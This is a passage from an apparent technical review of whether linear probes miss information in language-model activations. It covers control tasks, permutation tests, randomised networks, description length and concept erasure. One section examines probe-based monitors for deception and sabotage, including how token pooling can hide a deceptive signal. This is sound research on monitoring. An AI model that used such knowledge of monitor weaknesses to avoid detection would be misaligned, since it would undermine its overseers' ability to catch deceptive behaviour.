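In the third row, the MLP gained 29 points on lexemes and 31 on random labels. It must have memorised the random labels, but to apply them in new sentences it also had to recognise each word from its activation. The linear probe evidently missed some of that information about word identity. For lexemes, the control task is nearly the same as the real task, because both require the probe to recognise a word and look up its label. Subtracting the control score from the real score therefore removes the information we want to measure.

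That still doesn't show that word identity is encoded nonlinearly, because the two probes were also trained differently. The linear probe was a regression that minimised squared error, with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, while the MLP minimised cross-entropy. Suppose three equally common classes have the values −1, 0 and 1 on a single coordinate $x$. The regression gives the middle class a score of 1/3 everywhere and the outer classes scores of $1/3 - x/2$ and $1/3 + x/2$, so the middle class never scores higher than both of the others. A linear classifier with the scores $-2x$, 1 and $2x$ gets all three classes right, and training with cross-entropy would find scores like these. With thousands of lexemes and at most a few thousand coordinates, this problem could account for part of the MLP's advantage.

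The MLP reduced each activation to 64 numbers before choosing among thousands of lexemes, whereas the linear probe could use every coordinate. The MLP was therefore too narrow to reproduce every linear probe. At the last layer of GPT-2 Small, it identified only 7.5% of lexemes, compared with 53.0% for the linear probe. Since the linear probe could recover the information from the activations, the MLP's much lower accuracy must come from its design or training.

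Average accuracy can also hide a gap between the probes in rare categories. Across the layers of BERT Base, an older language model, the linear probe identified 76% of superlatives such as "fastest" and the MLP identified 94%. The test set had only 52 superlatives, so they barely affect the overall accuracy. Regression with squared error tends to give rare classes low scores, so a linear probe trained with cross-entropy might narrow this gap.

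### Correct and incorrect medical statements

Whether a statement is true matters more for monitoring a model than how a word is inflected. It is also less obvious from the text, because inflection is usually visible in a word's spelling. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes on four language models with 2–8 billion parameters to tell correct medical answers from incorrect ones.

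They took 500 exam questions, paired each with a right and a wrong answer, and used another language model to rewrite every pair in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial. They trained the probes on 800 textbook-style statements and tested them on 200 statements per style, from questions the probes had not seen. On textbook statements, the linear probe's AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.80 across the models. An MLP probe with 128 hidden units had a higher AUROC than the linear probe, by 0.037 on average over the 16 combinations of model and style. Linear probes trained on shuffled labels as a control had an average AUROC of 0.488.

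Mishra and colleagues conclude that the signal is mostly linear, partly because the confidence intervals for the MLP and the linear probe overlapped in 15 of the 16 combinations. This overlap is weak evidence because the intervals they report for textbook statements extend about 0.06 on each side, and two intervals that wide overlap unless the scores differ by about 0.12. They also caution that overlapping intervals do not show that two conditions are equal. Since they tested both probes on the same statements, an interval for the difference between the scores would have been more informative.

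The MLP's average gain of 0.037 could also arise without any nonlinear encoding. Mishra and colleagues tried a second linear probe, which uses the difference between the two class means as its weights. On clinical notes it beat the first linear probe in all four models, by 0.070 on average. They attribute this to regularisation, a penalty on large weights, which they think tied the first probe too closely to the textbook style. Switching linear probes therefore gained more on clinical notes than the MLP gained on average. If the MLP's training happened to avoid some of the same problem, that alone would have raised its score.

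Other features of the experiment could hide a real nonlinear encoding. The largest model's activations have 4,096 coordinates, so a linear probe can fit all 800 training labels. An MLP can therefore fit the training data without learning a nonlinear rule, even if such a rule would work better on new statements. Mishra and colleagues also tested the MLP at the layer where the linear probe had done best, but a nonlinear probe might do better at a different layer.

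The models' answers are indirect evidence that the linear probe did not miss much. Mishra and colleagues asked each model whether the statement was correct and measured the probability it gave to "Yes" relative to "No". For the two larger models, this measure separated correct from incorrect statements only about as well as the linear probe did, even though a model's remaining layers are a nonlinear readout of its activations. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a model may contain information that it doesn't use to answer.

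Changing the dataset had a much larger effect than changing the probe. When Mishra and colleagues applied the linear probe to other medical exams without retraining it, its AUROC fell by 0.12 on one and 0.21 on another. An MLP can learn more patterns specific to its training data than a linear probe can, so an advantage on one dataset might disappear or reverse on another. Tests of how much information a linear probe misses should use data like the training data, but choosing a monitor also requires tests on the kind of data it will be used on.

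### Spatial relations and rotation

A nonlinear probe cannot outperform a linear probe that already has perfect accuracy. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* compares linear and MLP probes that identify the relation between two objects, such as "above" or "behind", from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B. The sentences combined 61 objects with six relations, and the test used objects absent from the training set. Linear probes had 100% accuracy at the three layers tested, while the MLPs had 100%, 100% and 97%.

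The relation was stated in each sentence, so the probes may only have detected a word. The study has no control task to rule this out. It shows that linear probes can recover the relation, but it is weak evidence about concepts that a model has to infer.

In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) wrote 19,591 descriptions of someone who turns on the spot two to five times, by multiples of 90 degrees, and reports what is in view. Linear probes identified the direction and angle of each turn with more than 99% accuracy in most layers. The probes were much less accurate on the direction the person ended up facing, which the text does not state and the model has to infer.

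Yang and colleagues also tried MLP probes in preliminary experiments. The MLPs were more accurate overall, but the comparison between models and the rise and fall across layers stayed the same, so they used linear probes for the main results. Their appendix reports the improvement but not its size.

The improvement is hard to interpret because an MLP may be able to work out the final direction itself. If every turn were either 0 or 180 degrees, someone who turned twice would face the original way exactly when the two turns were equal. This is the two-bit concept again, so an MLP could find the final direction from two separately stored turns, even if the language model had never combined them. Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether the models had worked out the direction, and a linear probe is a sensible choice for that. For our question, the improvement suggests that the linear probe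 missed some information, but we can't tell how much.

### Probes for deception and sabotage

In the studies so far, each probe used the activation at one chosen position in the text. A monitor for deception may have to examine a long conversation in which only a few words are suspicious, so its designer must also decide how to combine activations from many positions.

*Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, distinguishes between extending a linear probe by adding parameters (capacity) and by using more layers or tokens (input span). Its MLP has 256 hidden units and uses the same layer and token as the linear probe, so comparing the two isolates the effect of capacity. The study also combines the probes from six layers into a linear ensemble and an MLP ensemble, which still use a single token.

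Two other probe designs in *Telling FIBS* use many tokens. One reduces the activations to a few dimensions and computes their mean and covariance over the text. The other is a small transformer that attends across tokens and layers. If either beats a single-token linear probe, the concept may still be encoded linearly at a token the linear probe didn't use.

Even when two probes use the same tokens, they can differ in how they pool them. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) includes logistic probes that average the activations over tokens and others that learn which tokens to emphasise. A typical attention probe of the second kind computes

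$$\text{score} = c + \sum_t \alpha_t\,(w\cdot h_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q\cdot h_t}}{\sum_s e^{q\cdot h_s}},$$

where $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$ and the weights $\alpha_t$ add up to 1. Training chooses both $w$, which detects the concept, and $q$, which determines how much each token counts. An averaging probe gives every token the same weight, so its score is linear in the activations. The attention probe's score is not, because the activations also determine the weights.

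Suppose a text has 100 tokens, and the linear score $w \cdot h_t$ has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 at each token. In deceptive texts, one token's score is higher by 3. Averaging the scores over all tokens reduces this difference to 0.03 and the noise to 0.1, so the AUROC is about 0.58. If another feature marks the relevant token, an attention probe can put nearly all its weight on that token and reach an AUROC of about 0.98. The attention probe does better here even though the concept is encoded linearly at that token.

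Averaging over tokens can also work better than an attention probe. If the evidence is spread evenly over the text, averaging is the best way to reduce noise, and an attention probe trained on few examples may emphasise the wrong tokens. A comparison meant to detect nonlinear encoding should therefore use the same pooling for both probes and change only the function applied after pooling.

Lee and Kondor used the same inputs for both probes, so the gap they found for a safety monitor does not have this problem. But their target was a mismatch between two features, so the result doesn't show how large the gap would be for deception or harmful requests themselves.

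### When the output layer reveals nothing

The logit lens applies a model's own output layer to an activation from an earlier layer and shows which tokens get the highest scores, so it doesn't require training a probe. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared it with other readouts on 12 tasks and six models with 7–9 billion parameters. The tasks included naming a country's capital, the colour of an object and the first letter of a word. Each task had 60–95 inputs, and each input appeared in eight differently worded prompts.

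The study began as an investigation of function vectors. To make one, Nadaf averaged the activations for prompts with worked examples of a task and subtracted the average for prompts without examples. Adding the resulting vector to the activation for a new prompt often makes the model perform the task. With a function vector for capitals, the base version of Llama gave the right answer 88% of the time. Yet without the vector, the logit lens ranked the right answer among its top ten tokens in at most 5.6% of cases at any layer.

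Nadaf counted a readout as successful if the correct answer was among its top ten tokens in more than 10% of cases. The table shows how many of the 72 model-task combinations each readout decoded when the ones above it had failed.

| Readout | Cases |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61 |
| Adjusted lens | 1 |
| MLP probe | 5 |
| None of these | 5 |

The adjusted lens, a simple version of the tuned lens, rescales and shifts each coordinate before applying the output layer. The MLP had 1,024 hidden units, and Nadaf tested it on inputs absent from its training data. It also had to beat a control task by at least five percentage points. The MLP's best result was for first letters on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, where the right letter was among its top ten guesses in 91% of cases, compared with 8% for the logit lens and 35% for the control.

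The adjusted lens succeeded only once, for first letters on the instruction-tuned Llama. Nadaf also lists this case among five in which a function vector worked, the logit lens failed and the MLP succeeded, so only four of those five can belong to the MLP row of the table. The fifth case in that row appears to be the only one in which both the function vector and the logit lens failed.

The experiment does not establish that the information only the MLP recovered is nonlinearly encoded, although Nadaf describes it that way. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the output layer scores the letter A by $x_1$ and the letter B by $-x_1$. If an earlier layer stores the letter in $x_2$, with +1 for A and −1 for B, the logit lens cannot read it. A trained linear probe could put all its weight on $x_2$ and make no mistakes. The model can still answer correctly if a later layer copies $x_2$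 to $x_1$.

The adjusted lens would fail in this example too, because rescaling each coordinate separately cannot move information between coordinates. Nadaf also trained the lens to imitate the model's final activations, not to predict the answers. The MLP was the first readout in the sequence trained on the correct answers, and Nadaf did not try a linear probe trained the same way. Such a probe might have succeeded in some or all of the five cases.

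The five cases in which every readout failed are also weaker evidence than they appear. Three of them concern the colours of objects, and there are so few common colours that ten guesses nearly always include the right one. The MLP succeeded 82–88% of the time across the six models, but 88–99% of the time on the control task. Nadaf was therefore right not to count the MLP's high scores as evidence of information about colour. But when the control score is so close to 100%, the MLP can't beat it by five points, so the test would miss the information even if it were there. Measuring how often the first guess was right would have left more room for a difference.

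In the fourth case, synonyms, Nadaf tested the MLP on new words. The right synonym for a new word had probably not been an answer in training, so the MLP had little chance of producing it. In the fifth case, first letters on the base version of Llama, the MLP beat the control by only about two points. This is better evidence that the information is hard to extract, but Nadaf acknowledges that a larger or longer-trained probe might find it.

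The success of a function vector also does not show that an activation already contains the answer in a hidden form. The vectors worked best when Nadaf added them at early layers, often 20 or more layers before the logit lens could detect an answer. The activation there may represent only the country and the wording of the prompt. The vector can then supply the instruction to name the capital, and later layers can retrieve the name.

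## Tests against shuffled labels and randomised networks

Interpretability researchers test how well a probe would do if the network had learned nothing about the concept, which comparing two probes does not show. They shuffle the labels or give the network random weights, then run the same probe again. They have mostly used these null models to limit claims based on linear probes. The stock-market studies instead used surrogates to argue that a linear measure misses some of the dependence.

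### Shuffling the labels

In a permutation test, the researcher computes the probe's score $T$ on the real labels, shuffles the labels $B$ times, and computes the score $T_b$ for each shuffle. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{1+B},$$

the same rank formula as for Fourier surrogates. Adding 1 to the top and bottom counts the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements, so the p-value can never be zero.

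In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, Zhao (2025) rated 636 short sentences from −5 (despair and self-blame) to +5 (compassion and peace). Linear probes predicted the ratings from five kinds of activation and explained 63–79% of their variance on held-out sentences. None of 200 shuffles of the ratings did as well, so every p-value was 1/201, or about 0.005. This is the lowest value that 200 shuffles can give, so the p-values don't distinguish the weakest probe from the strongest.

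A linear model using only counts of words and word pairs explained 44% of the variance. It would almost certainly have passed the permutation test too, since a model can predict almost none of the variance in shuffled ratings. The gap between 44% and 63–79% is therefore better evidence about the networks than the p-values are.

Small neural networks explained another 1–4 percentage points of the variance in the ratings. Zhao warns that this gain may reflect crude ratings. For example, if the rater used the ends of the scale too sparingly, a curved function of a single direction would fit the ratings better than a straight line. Shuffling the labels cannot show whether crude ratings caused the gain, because it removes both linear and nonlinear dependence.

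Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, probed 25 models for whether a sentence was grammatical, using the difference between the two class means as the probe's weights. For each test they fitted 100 probes to random samples, usually of 1,600 sentences, and compared their accuracy with that of probes fitted to shuffled labels. They counted the probing as successful if the probes fitted to real labels were at least 5% more accurate on average and a t-test found the difference significant.

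The 5% margin probably matters more than the t-test. When a dataset has 2,000 sentences, samples of 1,600 overlap heavily, so the 100 runs are not independent, and adding runs can make even a tiny difference statistically significant. Li and Kim based the margin on a control in which they probed the token just before a sentence becomes ungrammatical, when the model cannot yet detect the error. The control results ranged from −2.62% to 1.65%. Using the 5% margin, they found that grammaticality was linearly readable across a wide range of models and that the probes generalised to other grammatical rules.

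### What exchangeability requires

The permutation formula is valid only if the labels are exchangeable, meaning that under the null hypothesis every way of assigning them to the activations is equally likely. Independent examples satisfy this condition, but many probing datasets contain groups of related examples.

Suppose a researcher writes 50 sentences, gives each a yes/no label by flipping a coin, and adds 20 paraphrases of each with the same label. If paraphrases of the same sentence appear in both the training and test sets, a probe can memorise each sentence's label, and its accuracy may be close to 100% even though the labels mean nothing. Shuffling all 1,050 labels one by one breaks up the groups, so accuracy falls to about 50% and the test rejects the null hypothesis. The researcher can avoid this by shuffling the labels of the 50 sentences and giving each paraphrase its sentence's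 new label. Probes trained on these shuffled labels can then memorise sentences too, as in a control task.

A different problem arises when the two classes differ in more than the concept. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. Such a probe learns to separate the suspect questions from reference questions that the model probably never saw. In WikiMIA, a popular dataset for this, the two sets come from different periods, and a classifier could separate them with a balanced accuracy of about 86% without using anything the model computed.

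A permutation test on WikiMIA would correctly reject independence, because the activations do depend on which set a text came from. But this would not be evidence of memorisation, and Braun gives no verdict for this dataset. Braun requires reference questions that no reader could distinguish from the suspect ones, and few existing benchmarks have them.

Each shuffle also has to repeat every step that uses the labels. With a single held-out test set, shuffling the held-out labels is enough. Zhao and Braun reuse examples for both training and testing, so they shuffle all the labels and refit the probe each time. In Braun's simulations without contamination, a 5% test that resampled the questions without refitting the probe rejected in up to 8.7% of cases, compared with 2–2.5% for shuffles with refitting.

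Refitting can be quick. In ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, the held-out predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the list of labels. After about 6.5 seconds of preparation, Braun could run 2,000 shuffles in 2.4 seconds, whereas fitting a new probe from scratch for every shuffle would have taken about 1.9 hours in total. The same shortcut applies to ridge regression on products of coordinates, so a permutation test for a quadratic probe need not take much longer.

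Treating an estimated baseline as exact can make a p-value too small, as one of Braun's experiments shows. The experiment used models whose training data contained known copies of some test questions. Braun subtracted an estimated baseline from each probe's score, and one of four tests gave p = 0.0075. The shuffle test ignored the uncertainty in this baseline, whose standard deviation was 1.3–1.6 times that of the shuffled scores. Including the uncertainty raised the p-value to 0.0745. The apparent detection was also implausible because it came from the model trained on the questions 7 times, while the model trained on them 50 times showed nothing significant. Gaussian surrogates for activations have a similar weakness because they rely on estimated class means and covariances.

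### Randomised networks

Even a correct permutation test shows only that the activations contain information about the concept, which may have come straight from the input words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore proposes a stricter comparison, with networks that have the same architecture but random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. A standard analysis did not correct for the large number of tests, so it found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

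The paper also runs 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT with random weights. Some directions in the activations correlate with sentiment at the uncorrected 5% level, and a linear probe is more accurate than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would remove the individual correlations. The probe's accuracy is harder to dismiss, because a random network preserves information about sentiment. It gives each word its own random vector, so the average activation over a sentence depends on its words. A probe can learn that "awful" moves the average in a certain direction.

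The proposed test uses the same p-value formula, but each $T_b$ is the score of a probe trained on a newly randomised network. The paper reports three experiments, each with 100 randomised networks.

| Probe | Weights randomised | Trained network compared with chance | Trained network compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in BERT, 1,000 sentences | All | Better at every layer | Not significantly better at any layer |
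| Part of speech in BERT, 500 sentences | All | Better at every layer | Significantly better only in the middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of places in Pythia-160M | All except the embeddings | Far better, even in the embeddings | Significantly better in the final layers |

The sentiment result shows that a comparison with chance can mislead. The trained network did much better than chance, but some of the random networks did about as well. Its advantage over the random networks tended to grow in later layers.

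The place-name experiment repeats an earlier one that researchers had taken as a sign that language models contain a map of the world. A probe predicted coordinates with an $R^2$ of about 0.45 from the embeddings, which are the vectors assigned to tokens before the first layer. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer. Coordinates were slightly easier to read from the trained layers than from the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 times the standard deviation across the randomised networks. Training evidently made the later layers better at preserving or adding spatial information, but much of what the probe found was already in the embeddings. The embeddings are also trained, so the experiment does not show that an untrained network would encode where places are.

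Failing this test gives no reason to think that a layer lacks the information, because the test measures how much the trained network adds. The paper makes this point about parts of speech, which a linear probe can largely read from the token embeddings and which remain after those embeddings pass through random layers.

The number of randomised networks also limits how small the p-value can be. With 100 networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. Testing BERT's embeddings and all 12 layers involves 13 tests. Dividing the 5% threshold by 13 to correct for this lowers it to about 0.0038, which requires at least 259 randomised networks to reach.

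*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several other null models, and what a rejection means depends on which one is used. Reinitialising one block of layers tests whether that block matters, and a partly trained checkpoint can show whether later training matters. Another, a random rotation of the activations, is useless for an ordinary linear probe because the probe's weights can be rotated to match, which leaves its score unchanged. A rotation does affect both claims about single neurons and the scores of probes that multiply individual coordinates.

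Random layers can even turn a nonlinear relation into a linear one. In the two-bit example, a linear probe on the bits does no better than a constant guess at whether $a$ and $b$ are equal. If a layer contains a unit that computes $\max(0,\,2a+b)$, the unit's average output is 1.5 when the bits are equal and 0.5 when they differ. The class means then differ, so a linear probe on that layer can do better than a constant guess. Nearly any random weights would have a similar effect. So even if a linear probe can read such a concept from a trained network, the network may not have learned to compute it.

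For the same reason, a randomised network cannot isolate nonlinear dependence as Fourier surrogates do for stocks. The surrogates keep the linear dependence, whereas randomising the weights changes both linear and nonlinear dependence. A researcher could still use a randomised network to test whether training creates a nonlinear encoding, with the gap between a nonlinear and a linear probe as the statistic $T$. The Othello experiments by Li, Hopkins and colleagues allow a rough version of this test, because nonlinear probes were far more accurate than linear ones on the trained network but not on a random one. The gap therefore came from training, although it later disappeared when different labels were used.

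### Why a perfect test would find almost everything

A language model computes its activations from the prompt, so the activations cannot contain more information about a concept than the prompt does. This is the data-processing inequality. If $x$ is the prompt, $h$ the activations and $z$ the label, then

$$I(h;z) \le I(x;z).$$

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that the two sides of the inequality are normally equal. They assumed that no two sentences produce the same activations, so some function recovers the sentence from the activations. Applying the inequality to this function gives $I(x;z) \le I(h;z)$. A perfect probe would then measure how well sentences determine their grammatical properties, which is a fact about language, not the network.

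Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved the missing assumption for decoder-only transformers, the standard design for language models. The proof has four steps:

1. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their last-token activations is a real-analytic function of the weights, which roughly means that a power series describes it near every point. This requires smooth components, such as the GELU activation function.
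2. A function of this type is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that randomly drawn weights have no chance of landing in it.
3. For any two different prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that separate them, so the distance is not zero for all weights.
4. A step of gradient descent cannot squeeze a continuous distribution of weights onto such a thin set. Different prompts therefore still have different activations after any finite number of steps, with probability one.

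They also compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no identical pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. Their recovery algorithm reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens from the activations of GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds on average. It works from left to right, trying possible tokens until one produces the observed activation. It needs the activations at every position, and recovering a prompt efficiently from the last activation alone remains an open problem. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) accordingly treats a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse in practice.

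The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with finite precision. An activation with 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each has 65,536 bits. A token from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits to specify, so there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible activations, and some prompts must produce the same activation. But meaningful prompts are a tiny fraction of all token sequences, and the experiments suggest that such collisions are very rare among them.

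If the prompt determines the label, so does the activation, and the mutual information between activation and label is as high as it can be. With unlimited data, a dependence test would therefore detect every concept computable from the prompt, even those irrelevant to the network's task. The theorem also covers freshly initialised networks, so the test could not distinguish a trained network from a random one. It would also find that any imperfect linear probe misses information. The answer to the title question is then almost automatically yes, but that does not show how the network represents concepts.

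Real probes are far from this ideal. Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much information BERT's activations contain about parts of speech in 11 languages, choosing the best of 50 neural-network probes for each estimate. They compared BERT with fastText, which assigns each word the same vector in every sentence. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information, because they identify both the word and its context. But the estimate for BERT was lower in six languages. In Turkish, for example, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute these results to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data. They conclude that researchers should try to measure how easily a probe can extract the information.

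### Information that a limited probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had just proposed such a measure, the V-information mentioned earlier. It depends on a chosen family $\mathcal V$ of predictors:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h\to z) = H_{\mathcal V}(z) - H_{\mathcal V}(z\mid h).$$

Here $H_{\mathcal V}(z\mid h)$ is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any predictor in the family can reach with the activation, and $H_{\mathcal V}(z)$ is the lowest without it. If the family includes every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If it includes only linear predictions with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, usable information is proportional to $R^2$. The $R^2$ values for place coordinates therefore measure linearly usable information.

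Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with encryption. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the original text, but it is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Decryption increases the usable information without adding any mutual information. A network's layers can likewise increase the information that a linear probe can use. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because processing only makes existing information more usable.

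With this measure, we can define the information that linear probes miss in a way that does not make the answer automatic. Let $\mathcal L$ be the linear probes and $\mathcal Q$ a larger family that contains them, such as quadratic probes. The missed information is

$$\Delta = I_{\mathcal Q}(h\to z) - I_{\mathcal L}(h\to z).$$

$\Delta$ is 1 bit in the two-bit example. It is practically zero for a concept that only someone with a secret key could compute, even though a linear probe misses all the mutual information.

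The drawback is that $\Delta$ depends on $\mathcal Q$. For the six points with alternating labels on a circle, $\Delta$ is zero with quadratic probes and 1 bit with cubic ones. A claim about missed information should therefore specify which larger family was used. The choice also affects how much data the estimate needs. Xu and colleagues proved that the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ examples, but their bound is looser for more complex families.

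### Description length

Usable information describes the best probe in a family, regardless of how hard that probe is to find. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include this difficulty in the score. They imagine a sender who knows the activations and the labels, and who wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who knows only the activations. A good probe shortens the message by making the labels predictable, but the receiver also needs the probe.

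Their online code avoids sending the probe. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without compression, and both sides train the same probe on them. The sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block of labels, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and the process continues until all the labels have arrived. With $K$ classes and blocks that end at $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the total length is

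$$L = t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i\big(z_{t_i+1},\dots,z_{t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1},\dots,h_{t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels.

Suppose there are 10,000 balanced yes/no labels. A probe that learns a perfect rule after 100 labels gives a code of roughly 100 bits, while one that needs 5,000 labels gives a code of roughly 5,000 bits. Both probes finish with perfect accuracy, so accuracy alone would not distinguish them.

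Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which transmits the probe's weights explicitly and uses fewer bits for weights whose exact values don't matter. The two codes gave similar results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes them as the two standard methods for neural networks.

In their main experiment, a neural-network probe predicted 45 part-of-speech tags from ELMo, an older language model. The control task gave each word a random tag. The table shows online code lengths in thousands of bits.

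| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags, probably because a word always has the same random tag, while its real tag can depend on context. Pimentel and colleagues criticise control tasks for removing this ambiguity, and give the example of "love", which can be a noun or a verb. The code for the real tags at layer 0 was still much shorter, because the probe learned them from fewer examples. At layer 1 the accuracies differed by less than six points, but the random tags needed more than five times as many bits.

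Description length is also a fairer way to compare linear and nonlinear probes, because it increases when a flexible probe needs more examples to learn. In Lee and Kondor's agreement experiment, the full quadratic probe largely memorised its training pairs and would probably have had a greater description length than the rank-1 probe.

A surrogate test could use the difference between the linear and nonlinear probes' code lengths as its statistic. On Gaussian surrogates with a shared covariance, the best possible rule is linear, so the nonlinear probe should usually need more examples to learn it and have the longer code. If the nonlinear probe had the shorter code on the real activations, it would have learned useful structure that the linear probe could not represent, and using that structure would have shortened the code by more than learning it lengthened it.

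## What removing or editing the encoded concept shows

A Fourier surrogate keeps the linear dependence between two series and randomises everything else. Linear concept erasure instead removes the linear dependence, using the smallest edit to the activations that stops any linear probe from predicting the concept better than a constant guess. If a nonlinear probe can still predict the concept afterwards, some of the dependence was nonlinear. This test measures something slightly different from what linear probes miss, and it doesn't show whether the network uses the remaining information.

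### How linear erasure works

By the equal-means theorem, an edit defeats every linear probe exactly when it gives all classes the same average activation. Many edits do this, including setting every activation to zero. *LEACE* derives the affine edit that does it with the smallest mean squared change. For an activation $h$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the edit is

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W (h-\mu), \qquad W = (\Sigma^{1/2})^{+},$$

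where $^+$ denotes the (pseudo)inverse. The formula has four steps:

1. Subtract the mean and multiply by $W$. This "whitens" the activations, so that they have equal variance in every direction and no correlations.
2. Apply $P$, which keeps only the directions in which the whitened activations covary with the label.
3. Multiply by $W^+$ to return this part to the original scale.
4. Subtract it from the activation.

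For a yes/no concept, He and colleagues note, the edit removes at most one whitened direction. With $\delta = \mu_1-\mu_0$ for the difference between the class means, the formula then simplifies to

$$r(h) = h - s(h)\,\delta, \qquad s(h) = \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{+}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{+}\delta}.$$

$s(h)$ is the prediction of a least-squares linear probe, apart from its scale and offset. The edit moves each activation along the line between the class means, by an amount that depends on that prediction.

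In a small example from *LEACE*, $a$ and the label $z$ are independent, each ±1, and the activation is $(a, a+z)$. Setting the second coordinate to zero removes the label at an average squared change of 2. The optimal edit produces $(a,a)$, so (1, 2) becomes (1, 1). Its average squared change is only 1, because it keeps the part of the second coordinate that is independent of the label.

On BERT activations for short biographies, the edit reduced a logistic probe's accuracy on the person's gender to chance. The accuracy of a classifier for the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

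### What nonlinear probes recover afterwards

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) reports that nonlinear kernel classifiers could still identify gender with over 99% accuracy after it was linearly erased from BERT activations and GloVe word vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues then tried to erase gender from the larger set of features that a kernel implicitly uses, such as products of coordinates. A classifier with the same kernel could no longer recover gender, but classifiers with other kernels could.

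*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that linearly erasing a concept from a set of features protects only against classifiers that are linear in those features. Linear erasure would guarantee that the features are independent of the concept if the features were approximately Gaussian, but in general they are not.

Akbari and colleagues tested several erasure methods on the biographies and on two sets of tweets whose labels use dialect as a proxy for race. After erasure with the best earlier methods, the strongest nonlinear probe was still 8 to 14 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the larger class. Their own method, Obliviator, brought the probes' accuracy close to that baseline. It trains a series of encoders to minimise HSIC between the activations and the concept.

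*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses an encoder that compresses each activation to 512 numbers and a decoder that reconstructs the activation from this code and the concept label. Training penalises the reconstruction error and the HSIC between code and label. Since the decoder receives the label separately, the code can omit it without making the reconstruction worse. The table shows how accurately new probes predicted the concept from codes for BERT activations.

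| Probe | Gender, biographies | Dialect, first tweet set | Dialect, second tweet set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the larger class | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Neural network | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Kernel classifier | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

Most of these scores are near the baseline, but Simai and colleagues report the best of five training runs, which makes the method look somewhat better than a typical run would. On the first tweet set, the nearest-neighbour probe scored higher than the neural network, so a low score from one kind of probe is weak evidence that a concept has been removed.

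They also ran a permutation test with HSIC on 20 separate samples of tweets from each set. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test rejected independence every time for the original activations and never for the erased ones. With 5,000 tweets, it rejected independence for the erased activations in 13 of 20 samples from one set and 10 of 20 from the other. Some dependence therefore remained, although the smaller samples alone would have suggested that erasure was complete. The test may underestimate the remaining dependence, because training had minimised the same kind of statistic.

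Nonlinear erasure often destroys other information too. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) projects activations onto fewer dimensions, and the concept becomes steadily harder to recover as the number of dimensions falls. That alone doesn't show that the method found a nonlinear encoding, since discarding enough dimensions would remove any concept. In the biographies, when gender accuracy was about 56%, profession accuracy was about 74% with the method of Simai and colleagues but 56–61% with Obliviator. The amount of other information lost thus depends heavily on the method, so we can't use it to measure how closely two concepts are linked in a network.

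### What the leftover accuracy measures

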